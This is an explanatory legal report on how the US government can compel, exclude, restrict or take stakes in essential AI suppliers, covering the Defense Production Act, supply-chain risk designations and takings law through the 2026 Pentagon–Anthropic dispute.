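# Government power over essential AI suppliers in the United States: the legal tools, their limits, and the checks against abuse by the executive branch

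## What an essential AI supplier is, and who in government can give it orders

An essential AI supplier is a company whose models, chips or computing services the government or the economy could not quickly replace. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one such company. Between February and June 2026, the US government threatened to force it to supply the armed forces on the government's terms, then set out to exclude it from government contracts, and later restricted who could use two of its newest models. The statutes behind these actions were all written before today's most capable general-purpose AI models existed. Anyone drafting a new law has to decide which of these powers the government should keep and who should be able to stop it from misusing them.

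Whether a supplier is essential depends heavily on how quickly the government can replace it. Until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could run in the classified cloud of the Pentagon (the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War), according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. By May 1, the Pentagon had agreed with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their models and services in classified systems, according to *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm. A supplier can therefore become less essential within months, although signing an agreement does not immediately provide a working replacement. When President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, he gave the heavier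 users, including the Pentagon, six months to do so.

### The layers of supply

AI runs on chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia accounts for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Nvidia designs chips but does not make them. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that each chip needs, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the machines that etch the finest features onto silicon.

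A government short of chips may want to command a chip designer or memory maker to fill its orders first. It may also want to exclude a maker whose parts it distrusts, or restrict sales to a rival, as the United States has done with advanced AI chips for China since October 2022. When only one domestic firm is left, the government may want to own part of it. The federal government's $8.9 billion stake in Intel amounts to an endorsement of the only US-headquartered company able to produce advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. Commands are less powerful than they look in this industry, because they can put the Pentagon ahead of Nvidia's other customers but do not increase the number of chips a plant in Taiwan produces.

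Cloud companies run the data centers that house AI chips and rent out the computing power. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as getting almost all their computing power from cloud providers, OpenAI chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A government order to a cloud provider can therefore also affect the AI developers that rent from it. In a crisis, a government might command capacity for its own use. It might also bar a provider it distrusts from holding official data, or restrict what foreign customers can rent. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip, for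 example, may still be able to rent one. If the government owned a stake in a cloud company, it would have some say over who gets capacity when there is not enough.

Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and the leading developers no longer disclose how large their most demanding systems are or what went into training them, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. A government that wants such a model has to get it from its maker. A model's value lies in its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. Most customers never hold the weights and instead use the model over a network, so the company can change it or switch it off the same day, which a chip maker cannot do to a chip it has already sold.

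That continuing control explains much of what officials want at this layer. They may want to force a maker to let them use its model without its conditions, or to exclude a maker who might restrict its model at a bad moment. They may want to restrict access to a model because of what it can do. Anthropic itself gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 50 partners in April 2026 because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials may also want money. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes the president's interest in government stakes in the AI giants and calculates that a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion.

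### Where a president's power over a company comes from

An American president has no general power to give orders to private companies. The authority for an order must come from the Constitution or a statute, and in practice it nearly always comes from a statute. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed, but it gives Congress the power to regulate commerce, raise revenue and supply the armed forces. It gives the president no express emergency powers, as Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, but modern presidents have claimed inherent ones. The Supreme Court has said little about whether such powers exist, but it has made clear that Congress, acting within its own powers, may constrain any that the president has.

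Congress delegates authority by statute. The president usually delegates it further, so a cabinet secretary or lower official often signs the order. For instance, six agencies hold the president's powers to direct industrial production under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls. The Pentagon decides for itself which vendors to treat as a risk to its supply chain.

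Some delegated powers are always available, but others can be used only after the president declares an emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires the president to declare the emergency formally and name the statute he means to use, and it gives Congress a way to overrule him, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* explains. Presidents most often name the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers dealings with a foreign element when the threat comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. IEEPA was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies counted in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey by the legal research institute LawAI. A declaration can also stay in use after the events that prompted it. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and President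 Biden relied on it in his 2023 AI order to have cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers.

An emergency declaration lets the president use a statute's emergency powers but does not broaden them. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not let the president impose tariffs. The Act allows him to "regulate" imports, and the government argued that a tariff is a way of regulating. Six justices disagreed, reasoning that none of the other eight verbs listed with "regulate" raises revenue and that Congress delegates the power to tax only expressly. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) explains that three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires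 clear authorization from Congress before the executive takes a step of vast economic or political significance. The other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough, so the major questions reasoning is not binding precedent.

Even so, a president who claimed that an old emergency statute gave him the power to license AI models would have to answer both arguments. The Court read IEEPA more narrowly than a trade law that lets the president take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports. Drafters who use that phrase in a new law should expect it to give the president broad power.

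### Youngstown and Jackson's three categories

The leading case on whether the president can act without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union announced a strike, and President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take control of the nation's steel mills. The Taft–Hartley Act let him order the strikers back to work for eighty days instead, but Congress had passed it over his veto and many regarded it as anti-labor, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The mill owners sued, and the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president authority to seize the mills, according to the summary in the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

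Lawyers mostly remember *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* for Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, in which he argued that a president's power grows or shrinks depending on what Congress has done.

The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, because he then has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate. On August 26, 2022, the Commerce Department wrote to Nvidia that exporting certain chips to China and Russia required a license, effective immediately. Congress had delegated the control of exports, so a court would have started by presuming the order lawful. A challenger could still have won by showing that the order went beyond the statute, or that the Constitution forbids any part of the federal government to do such a thing.

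Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, a president's order to a company falls in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". He expected such cases to depend more on events than on legal theory. An example would be an order requiring every developer to submit new models for government testing before release, with no statute authorizing or forbidding it. The government would cite national security and the fact that Congress had not prohibited the order. The developers would answer that a president must point to a law to bind private companies at home, and after *Youngstown* their argument looks stronger.

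The president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. If a developer refused the Pentagon's terms and the president, citing no statute, sent officials to occupy a data center and copy the model weights, he would be repeating what Truman did in the steel case. Jackson wrote that Congress had already laid down ways to obtain what the government needed from industry, and that Truman chose a different and inconsistent one. Jackson added that command of the armed forces does not entitle a president to seize property without legal authority merely because it is "important or even essential" to the military.

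### Four kinds of tool

The powers that the government used or threatened in 2026, and those it might use next, do four different things to a company.

| What the government does | Legal basis | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Compels supply | Defense Production Act, Title I: priority orders (fill this government-backed contract before others) and allocation (directing who receives materials, services and facilities) | The president, and six agencies by delegation |
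| Excludes a vendor from contracts | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713: supply-chain risk designations | The Pentagon under the first; heads of agencies, the Pentagon included, under the second |
| Restricts access | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, through the Export Administration Regulations; IEEPA in a declared emergency | The Commerce Department; the president |
| Gains influence by agreement or ownership | Procurement Act for contract terms; Defense Production Act, Titles III and VII, for subsidies and industry agreements; CHIPS Act money for the Intel stake | The White House and the agency that holds the contract or the money |

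These laws all fit AI loosely. The framers of the Defense Production Act had steel mills and tank factories in mind, as Lawfare observed during the February dispute. Export law concerns foreign access, but it also applies inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export (a "deemed export"). An is-informed letter, like the one to Nvidia, can impose a license requirement on one company overnight. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and LawAI found it unclear whether model weights qualify. An older law, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, lets a president close or take over certain electronic devices in a war or national emergency. It might cover data centers, but nobody knows whether a court would agree. None of these statutes explicitly provides for a halt order, meaning a government order to stop, restrict or withdraw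 an AI model.

The government needs the least legal authority when it influences suppliers by agreement. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites no particular statute as its authority. It sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and it disclaims any intention to create mandatory licensing. The government has also acquired its ownership stakes in companies by consent so far. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that this consent formally distinguishes the stakes from Truman's seizure of the steel mills, but allows that some companies may have consented under duress. The government can use its power to block a deal to obtain consent, as when the administration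 made clear that it would not permit a foreign takeover of US Steel unless the government got a stake.

### The events of 2026

On February 24 Pentagon officials gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept their terms, threatening to designate it a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). On February 27 President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon formally notified Congress and the company in March. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, and on March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one of two parallel designations. Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on June 2. On June 12 the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's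 Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and it lifted the restriction on June 30. On August 27 the California judge struck down the designation already blocked, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other. By mid-November members of the newly elected Congress were showing interest in AI legislation.

### Two dangers

A government may be too weak to stop a dangerous system or to secure a supply it cannot do without. LawAI reviewed the existing authorities and concluded that together they would not provide a working system for tracking and licensing frontier models. Developers have begun to ask for rules. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, argues that this should end the debate over whether government must act, and calls Congress unprepared. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, instead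 sees heavy-handed regulation as the danger and hopes for a lighter law. Even a light law, though, has to settle what officials may do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

The other danger is that the executive will use its control of AI to punish a critic, reward a friend, or gain a capability that Congress never meant it to have. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the California judge's finding that the government had acted from a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it. The appeals court, ruling two to one on the parallel designation, thought the Pentagon had enough evidence to doubt that Claude would be reliable in military operations. Judges can disagree this much about one dispute, so a statute that relies on officials' good motives offers little protection.

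Jackson concluded from the experience of other countries that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend basic rights without parliament's consent. Governments across the political spectrum used this power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler had the rights suspended permanently. Britain gave its ministers enormous powers in both world wars but remained a free country because Parliament could dismiss them.

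Reducing one of the two dangers need not make the other worse. When the law has a gap, officials are tempted to use whatever statute is available. In June they used export controls, and an order about foreign nationals ended with Anthropic cutting off every customer, including Americans. A clear power with firm limits might have done less damage, but it would be hard to enact, since a bill that limits the president needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

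## Can the government force an AI company to supply it?

The government can use the Defense Production Act to make an AI company serve it ahead of other customers, as long as it wants something the company already sells. Its legal position weakens as it asks for more: the same model without the company's usage limits, a share of the company's computing capacity, a retrained model, or a copy of the weights. No court has ruled on any of these demands, so any analysis has to start with the text of the 1950 Act, the Commerce Department's regulations, and old cases about pepper, herbicide and airliners.

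### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Defense Production Act is in force until December 11, 2026. Congress gave the Act an expiry date in 1950 and has renewed it at least 53 times since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The last long renewal expired on September 30, 2025, and the Act lapsed until Congress revived it in November, with a new expiry date of January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The yearly defense authorization law then extended it to September 30, 2026, and section 2004 of a stopgap funding law extended it to December 11 (Congressional Record, September 1, 2026). The president signed the stopgap on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

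If the Defense Production Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new contracts with a priority rating or add one to an existing contract until Congress renews the Act. But contracts that already carry a rating continue, and agencies can arguably place new orders under them, as the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains. Four provisions never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). One of them protects companies from lawsuits for obeying an order, and another bars wage and price controls that Congress has not approved.

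### Priority orders, compelled contracts and allocation

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4511) lets the president require a company to perform contracts that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others. In practice, an agency puts a rating on its contract, and the supplier must give that contract priority. The supplier must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a priority order for servers can reach the firm that makes the memory chips. The Pentagon routinely uses this power for software and IT services as well as weapons (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

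Besides giving some orders priority, the president may require their "acceptance and performance" by anyone he finds capable of doing the work. It is unclear whether he can require a company to do work it has never done. In March 2020 President Trump told his health secretary to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which it had never produced. General Motors was already preparing to build them with a specialist firm and accepted the contract without challenging it in court, so the episode shows how the executive branch interprets the power but not whether a judge would agree.

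James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whose work Rozenshtein draws on, reports that federal emergency agencies take the same broad view. Baker disagrees with them because he thinks Congress would have needed to grant such a power clearly. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may by default refuse a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", but the department can remove that default for any particular order.

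Allocation is the broadest of the three powers. It lets the president decide who receives materials, services and facilities, and how much, "upon such conditions" as he thinks the national defense requires. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. During the pandemic both the Trump and Biden administrations used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. Between those episodes the executive almost never used allocation. In the California energy crisis of 2001, Presidents Clinton and Bush ordered gas companies to keep supplying a nearly insolvent utility, but those orders gave priority to one buyer rather than rationing the market.

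Under the Commerce Department's rules, officials are to use allocation only when priority orders would fall short or would badly disrupt the economy, and to spread the burden fairly among suppliers. An allocation order can require a company to set capacity aside for future government work, take or stop certain actions, or stay within a maximum quantity for a given use.

Section 101(b) requires the president to make two findings before the government can "control the general distribution of any material in the marketplace". He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without dislocating the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition on the whole of Title I, but the statute requires them only for this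 kind of control. The Pentagon could buy 10,000 chips ahead of everyone else without the findings, but the Commerce Department would need them to tell Nvidia which civilian customers may have the rest. Section 101(b) also mentions only materials, while section 101(a) covers services and facilities too, so government lawyers would argue that an order about rented computing or model access does not require the findings.

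These powers belong to the president, who has delegated them to the Commerce Secretary for most of industry, including AI. The Pentagon can place priority orders with Commerce's permission, but it needs Commerce to override a company's refusal or to allocate supplies. The president can change these delegations unilaterally. In September, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave the Interior Secretary a share of the authority over energy.

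### How wide "national defense" has become

Every one of these orders has to promote the national defense, but that requirement is no longer a real limit because the Act's definition now covers energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress added emergency preparedness to the definition in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003.

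Presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly. Biden's administration invoked the Act for clean energy technology. In April 2026 President Trump determined that natural gas transmission and storage were essential to the national defense. In October he announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The administration expected this to lower fuel prices, but CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) found experts skeptical. These were subsidies under Title III, which companies could decline, but the same definition governs commands under Title I. A president who can treat a refinery as national defense can easily do the same with an AI model that the armed forces run on classified systems, so it would be futile for an AI company to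 fight an order on that ground.

### Compulsory information and the reporting duty of 2023

Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the president demand reports, records and sworn testimony from anyone, and inspect premises and property, as far as is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and satisfy themselves that no agency already has the data. The Commerce Department has long used the section to survey industries that the armed forces depend on.

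In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report when they trained, or planned to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to tell the government how they were training it, who held the weights and how they protected them, and how the model had done in safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

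Republicans had some grounds for calling the duty overreach, because the Act is about production and the government was not planning to order anything from these companies. The order's defenders argued that officials cannot judge what industry could supply, or how far the country should rely on it, without knowing what the models can do and how secure they are. Both are reasonable readings of "necessary or appropriate", and no court has chosen between them because no developer challenged the order. Rozenshtein observes that the precedent makes it harder for an AI company to claim that the Act does not reach AI at all, but does not make every later demand lawful.

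The revocation ended the duty to report, but a later president could restore it by executive order as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. Section 705 only allows the government to collect information, however. An official who learned from a report that a model was dangerous would need another law to stop its release.

### Penalties and the liability shield

Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Withholding information carries the same penalty. The fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Executives will care more about the prison term and the government's right to seek an injunction, since defying a judge brings further penalties. An AI company will therefore most likely comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days.

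Section 707 protects a company that obeys an order from liability for breaking other contracts as a result, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering jets late during the Vietnam War. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that this protection could cover delays caused by putting military orders first, even when the government had asked for this informally. Section 707 would probably also protect an AI company from a lawsuit by a bank that lost its AI service because of a priority order.

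The legal protection for compelled suppliers gives them a defense against lawsuits, but it doesn't require the government to reimburse them if they settle. Chemical companies that had made Agent Orange under government compulsion settled with sick veterans and then asked the government to pay them back, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). An AI developer forced to supply a model for uses it considers unsafe would have a defense if someone sued over the results, but it would have to pay for any settlement itself.

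### The threat against Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that within 180 days all Pentagon AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, terms the Pentagon had accepted when it signed. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act.

He did not spell out what he would order. An order for priority access to Claude on the usual terms would have been easy to defend, but the Pentagon already had Claude and didn't need priority. It wanted the same model without the contractual limits. The government could have argued that this was an existing product on new terms, since the weights and capabilities would be identical. Anthropic would have answered that the limits were part of the service and that it sold Claude to nobody without them. Charlie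 Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument a "slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power makes the government's argument the stronger one.

Anthropic's legal position would have depended a good deal on which power the government chose. The regulations let a supplier reject a priority order when the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Section 707 forbids a supplier to impose different terms on priority orders than on comparable ones, but a company that holds every customer to the same limits is not doing that. Anthropic therefore had the better case under the priority power, at least until Commerce overrode the regulation. Under the allocation power, the government could point to the words "upon such conditions". But the conditions in an allocation have traditionally concerned how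 much of a material, such as copper, each buyer gets, and a court that had just read "regulate" narrowly in the tariff case might be reluctant to read that phrase as authorizing a whole policy on military AI.

A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the restraints built into the model would have been much weaker, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government could reply that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing a "critical technology item". But section 101 exempts contracts of employment, so officials can order a company to do the work but cannot order its engineers to stay and do it. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that the government was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to confer.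 The FBI relied on a general procedural statute, whereas the Act expressly grants a power to compel, so the government would have a stronger legal basis this time. It would also face a free-speech claim based on the argument that training a model involves editorial choices. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

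None of this came before a judge. When the deadline arrived, the government turned to excluding Anthropic from its contracts. That was hard to reconcile with the threat, since officials had proposed in the same week to commandeer a product as essential and to ban it as a risk. The threat was still useful because, as Baker notes, an official can get what he wants just by having a power available, without invoking it, and the less certain the law is, the more a company risks by defying the threat.

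### A handover of the weights

If the Pentagon decided it could not depend on a company able to switch off its model, it might demand a copy of the weights. Government lawyers could argue that weights are a "material", because the Act's definition includes some technical information, and that the president may decide who receives materials. They could also argue that section 705 lets officials inspect a company's property. That might allow an inspector to examine the weights on site, but inspection does not include using them to run military systems.

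The history of the Act counts heavily against such an order. In 1950 Congress put the power to requisition property in a separate part, Title II, which it let expire on June 30, 1953, according to a note in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. Congress renewed only three of the seven original titles in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. If the allocation power already let the president take a permanent copy of a company's property, Congress would have had little need for Title II. The Commerce rules also count against such an order, since by default a supplier may refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in two years.

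A company that has already installed copies of its model in customers' own data centers is easier to compel, because the government could ask for a copy as an existing product, on the terms other buyers get.

### An order for 30% of a lab's chips

A hypothetical lab runs 500,000 AI chips, using 300,000 to serve paying customers and 200,000 to train new models and do research. The Pentagon wants 30% of the total, or 150,000 chips, for a year.

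If the Pentagon places a priority order for 150,000 chips, the lab can probably refuse. It sells the use of its model and has never rented out bare chips, so by default this is a service it does not perform. If the Pentagon instead orders as much use of the model as 150,000 chips can provide, which puts the same number of chips to government work, the lab has to accept because it already sells twice that amount. To fill the order, the lab must halve its service to other customers, cut its research computing from 200,000 chips to 50,000, or do some of both. Title I does not specify which, and it does not cap the share the government can claim.

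If the Pentagon insists on chips alone, so that it can run another company's model on them, it needs the Commerce Department to issue an allocation order. The Act's text supports such an order better than one might guess, because a data center easily fits the definition of "facilities." The lab's best objection would be that officials had singled it out. If four other labs are the same size, the five have 2.5 million chips in total, and spreading the 150,000-chip demand evenly would take 30,000 from each lab, or 6% of its chips. Taking all 150,000 from a company that had just criticized the administration would look like punishment. The lab could also demand the findings required by section 101(b), especially if the order also determined which civilian customers got the remaining chips.

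The government would also have to pay for the order. Renting 150,000 chips at a market rate of $2.50 per chip per hour costs about $3.3 billion a year. The lab may not charge the government more than it charges comparable customers, but the Act does not let the government pay less than they do. The Pentagon would need $3.3 billion that Congress had appropriated for such a purpose, and for an order this large, that may be a firmer limit than anything in Title I.

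Most labs rent their chips, which puts them in a worse position than the lab in the example. The Pentagon could send its order to the cloud company, which does sell chip time and would have no ground for refusing. The lab would lose capacity, the liability shield would prevent it from suing the cloud company, and it would probably get nothing from the government. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a firm called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had taken the steel, not Omnia's contract, and owed Omnia nothing. If Congress wants the government to compensate displaced customers, it has to provide for that in the statute.

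### Outright seizure and what it would cost

A president would need a statute to take over an AI company or to take its weights permanently, as the Supreme Court ruled in Truman's steel case. Title II of the Defense Production Act was the obvious one until it lapsed in 1953. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 (50 U.S.C. 3816), which is still in force, lets the president order articles or materials for the armed forces from any plant, mine or other facility able to produce them, and take possession of the facility if the owner refuses. Another old law gives similar powers during a war or when war is imminent.

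An administration might try to use section 18 against an AI developer that refused a Pentagon order. But the drafters had physical goods in mind, and "articles or materials" poorly describes a model provided over a network. Taking possession of a data center would also not give the government ownership of what is stored there. The general condemnation laws apply to land. A separate statute (28 U.S.C. 1498) lets the government use a patent or copyright and pay later, but it does not force anyone to hand over a secret file. If Congress wanted to allow seizure, it would have to name the weights, the facilities and the technical help needed to run them, and state what would justify taking each.

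The government would also have to pay. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, which normally means the property's market value on the day of the taking, not its value to the government. An owner may get less than it hoped for. When the War Department took a trader's black pepper during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the official ceiling price was enough. If the government took a data center for a limited time, compensation would start from a market rent. The owner might get more if its customers left in the meantime, because in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) the Court held that the Army owed a laundry for the loss of its customer routes as well as for the use of its plant.

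Weights are harder to value. The Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, and closely guarded weights should qualify. But hardly anyone buys or sells the weights of a frontier model, so there is no market price. The compensation would depend largely on what the government did with its copy. If the Pentagon ran the model only on its own classified systems, the company would keep its other customers and lose roughly the license fee the Pentagon would otherwise have paid. If officials gave the weights to a competitor or let them leak, the company could lose the exclusivity that made them valuable, and its claim might approach the value of the whole product.

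Owners generally have to allow a lawful taking and sue for compensation afterwards in the Court of Federal Claims. If no statute authorizes the taking, they can ask a judge to stop it, as the steel companies did to get their mills back, and an offer of compensation does not make the taking lawful.

### Critics, defenders and the reform bill

Most criticism of the Act is about money. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime measure into a general tool for subsidizing industries they favor. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a recent case, a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. The law professor Dan Farber, in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026),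 finds the Act's power to give companies orders more striking, and remarks that a truly socialist president would do well to read the Act carefully.

Defenders answer that markets do not prepare for wars and epidemics. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren calls the Act an important tool for bringing supply chains home and responding to emergencies. She and Tim Scott, a Republican, had introduced the renewal. During the pandemic, some members of Congress complained that the Trump administration was too slow to use the Act. The case for ordinary priority orders is obvious, because the armed forces sometimes need things first and the supplier gets paid. The case is much weaker for the untested powers, which the government has managed without for most of seventy years.

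The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the main reform proposal, would renew the DPA until September 2031. As introduced, the bill strikes "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president would have to deem an order necessary. It would also limit Title I to national emergencies declared by the president, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill would raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000 and create a subcommittee on emerging technologies, including AI.

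The emergency condition would have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out, because he would have needed an emergency that an unrestricted Claude would help address. He could still have carried it out, since presidents declare emergencies on their own authority and keep many open for years. The condition could also hinder routine military purchasing in peacetime, which may tempt presidents to keep an emergency open just for that. None of the Title I changes that the Congressional Research Service describes settles the questions that mattered in February: whether the government can compel a company to supply a product it does not sell, and whether the "conditions" of an allocation can override a supplier's limits on use.

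The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. In June its sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson, tried to attach it to the annual defense bill as an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). By mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill, and in September Congress changed only the expiry date.

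## Can the government shut an AI company out of public contracts?

The Pentagon can exclude an AI company from its contracts, and from other companies' work on those contracts, by formally finding that the company's products are a supply-chain risk. It did this to Anthropic in March 2026, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision on September 25. The government cannot bar defense contractors from all business with the company, as Defense Secretary Hegseth tried to do, and its own lawyers have conceded this. Much of the law between those two points is unsettled, because a month before the appeals ruling, a judge in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation and struck it down.

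An agency that wants to stop buying from a company rarely needs a special power. It can let a contract expire, end it early for the government's convenience, or write "any lawful use" into the next contract and buy from whoever accepts that term. For fraud or serious failures, the ordinary debarment rules let an agency bar a contractor across the government, usually for up to three years, after notice and a chance to respond. A supply-chain risk designation can be much faster than debarment and, unlike a decision not to buy, also restricts other contractors' use of the company's product.

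### Two statutes, three powers

Only the Pentagon can use section 3252 of title 10. Congress enacted it in 2010 because it feared that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The section lets the Defense Secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as intelligence, command and weapons systems. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise "subvert" it in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying the law referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

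The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 contains two powers. One is used through the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency committee chaired by an official from the White House budget office. The Council studies a supplier and recommends an order. The Homeland Security Secretary can then issue it for civilian agencies, the Defense Secretary for the Pentagon, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. If all three issue it, the supplier is excluded from the whole executive branch. The first order under this power, in September 2025, was against Acronis, a Swiss software company. The government did not use the Council against Anthropic.

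The 2018 Act also lets an agency head act alone on that agency's purchases, under 41 U.S.C. 4713. The Pentagon used this power against Anthropic alongside section 3252. Section 4713 defines supply-chain risk similarly to the older section 3252, but it covers "any person" rather than an adversary, adds the extraction of data, and replaces "otherwise subvert" with "otherwise manipulate". An American company with no hostile intent therefore fits the newer definition more easily.

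| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Council-led orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Defense Secretary or a service secretary | The head of any executive agency | One of three officials, on the Council's recommendation |
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's | Any person's |
| Findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two | The recommendation must explain the risk and why less intrusive measures would not do |
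| Notice to the company | None required beforehand | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter is urgent | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand |
| Report to Congress | The basis for the decision and the milder measures considered | The same | Notice of each order |
| Reach | Contracts and subcontracts for the Pentagon's national security systems | The agency's information technology more widely, including subcontracts | The systems each order names, up to the whole executive branch |
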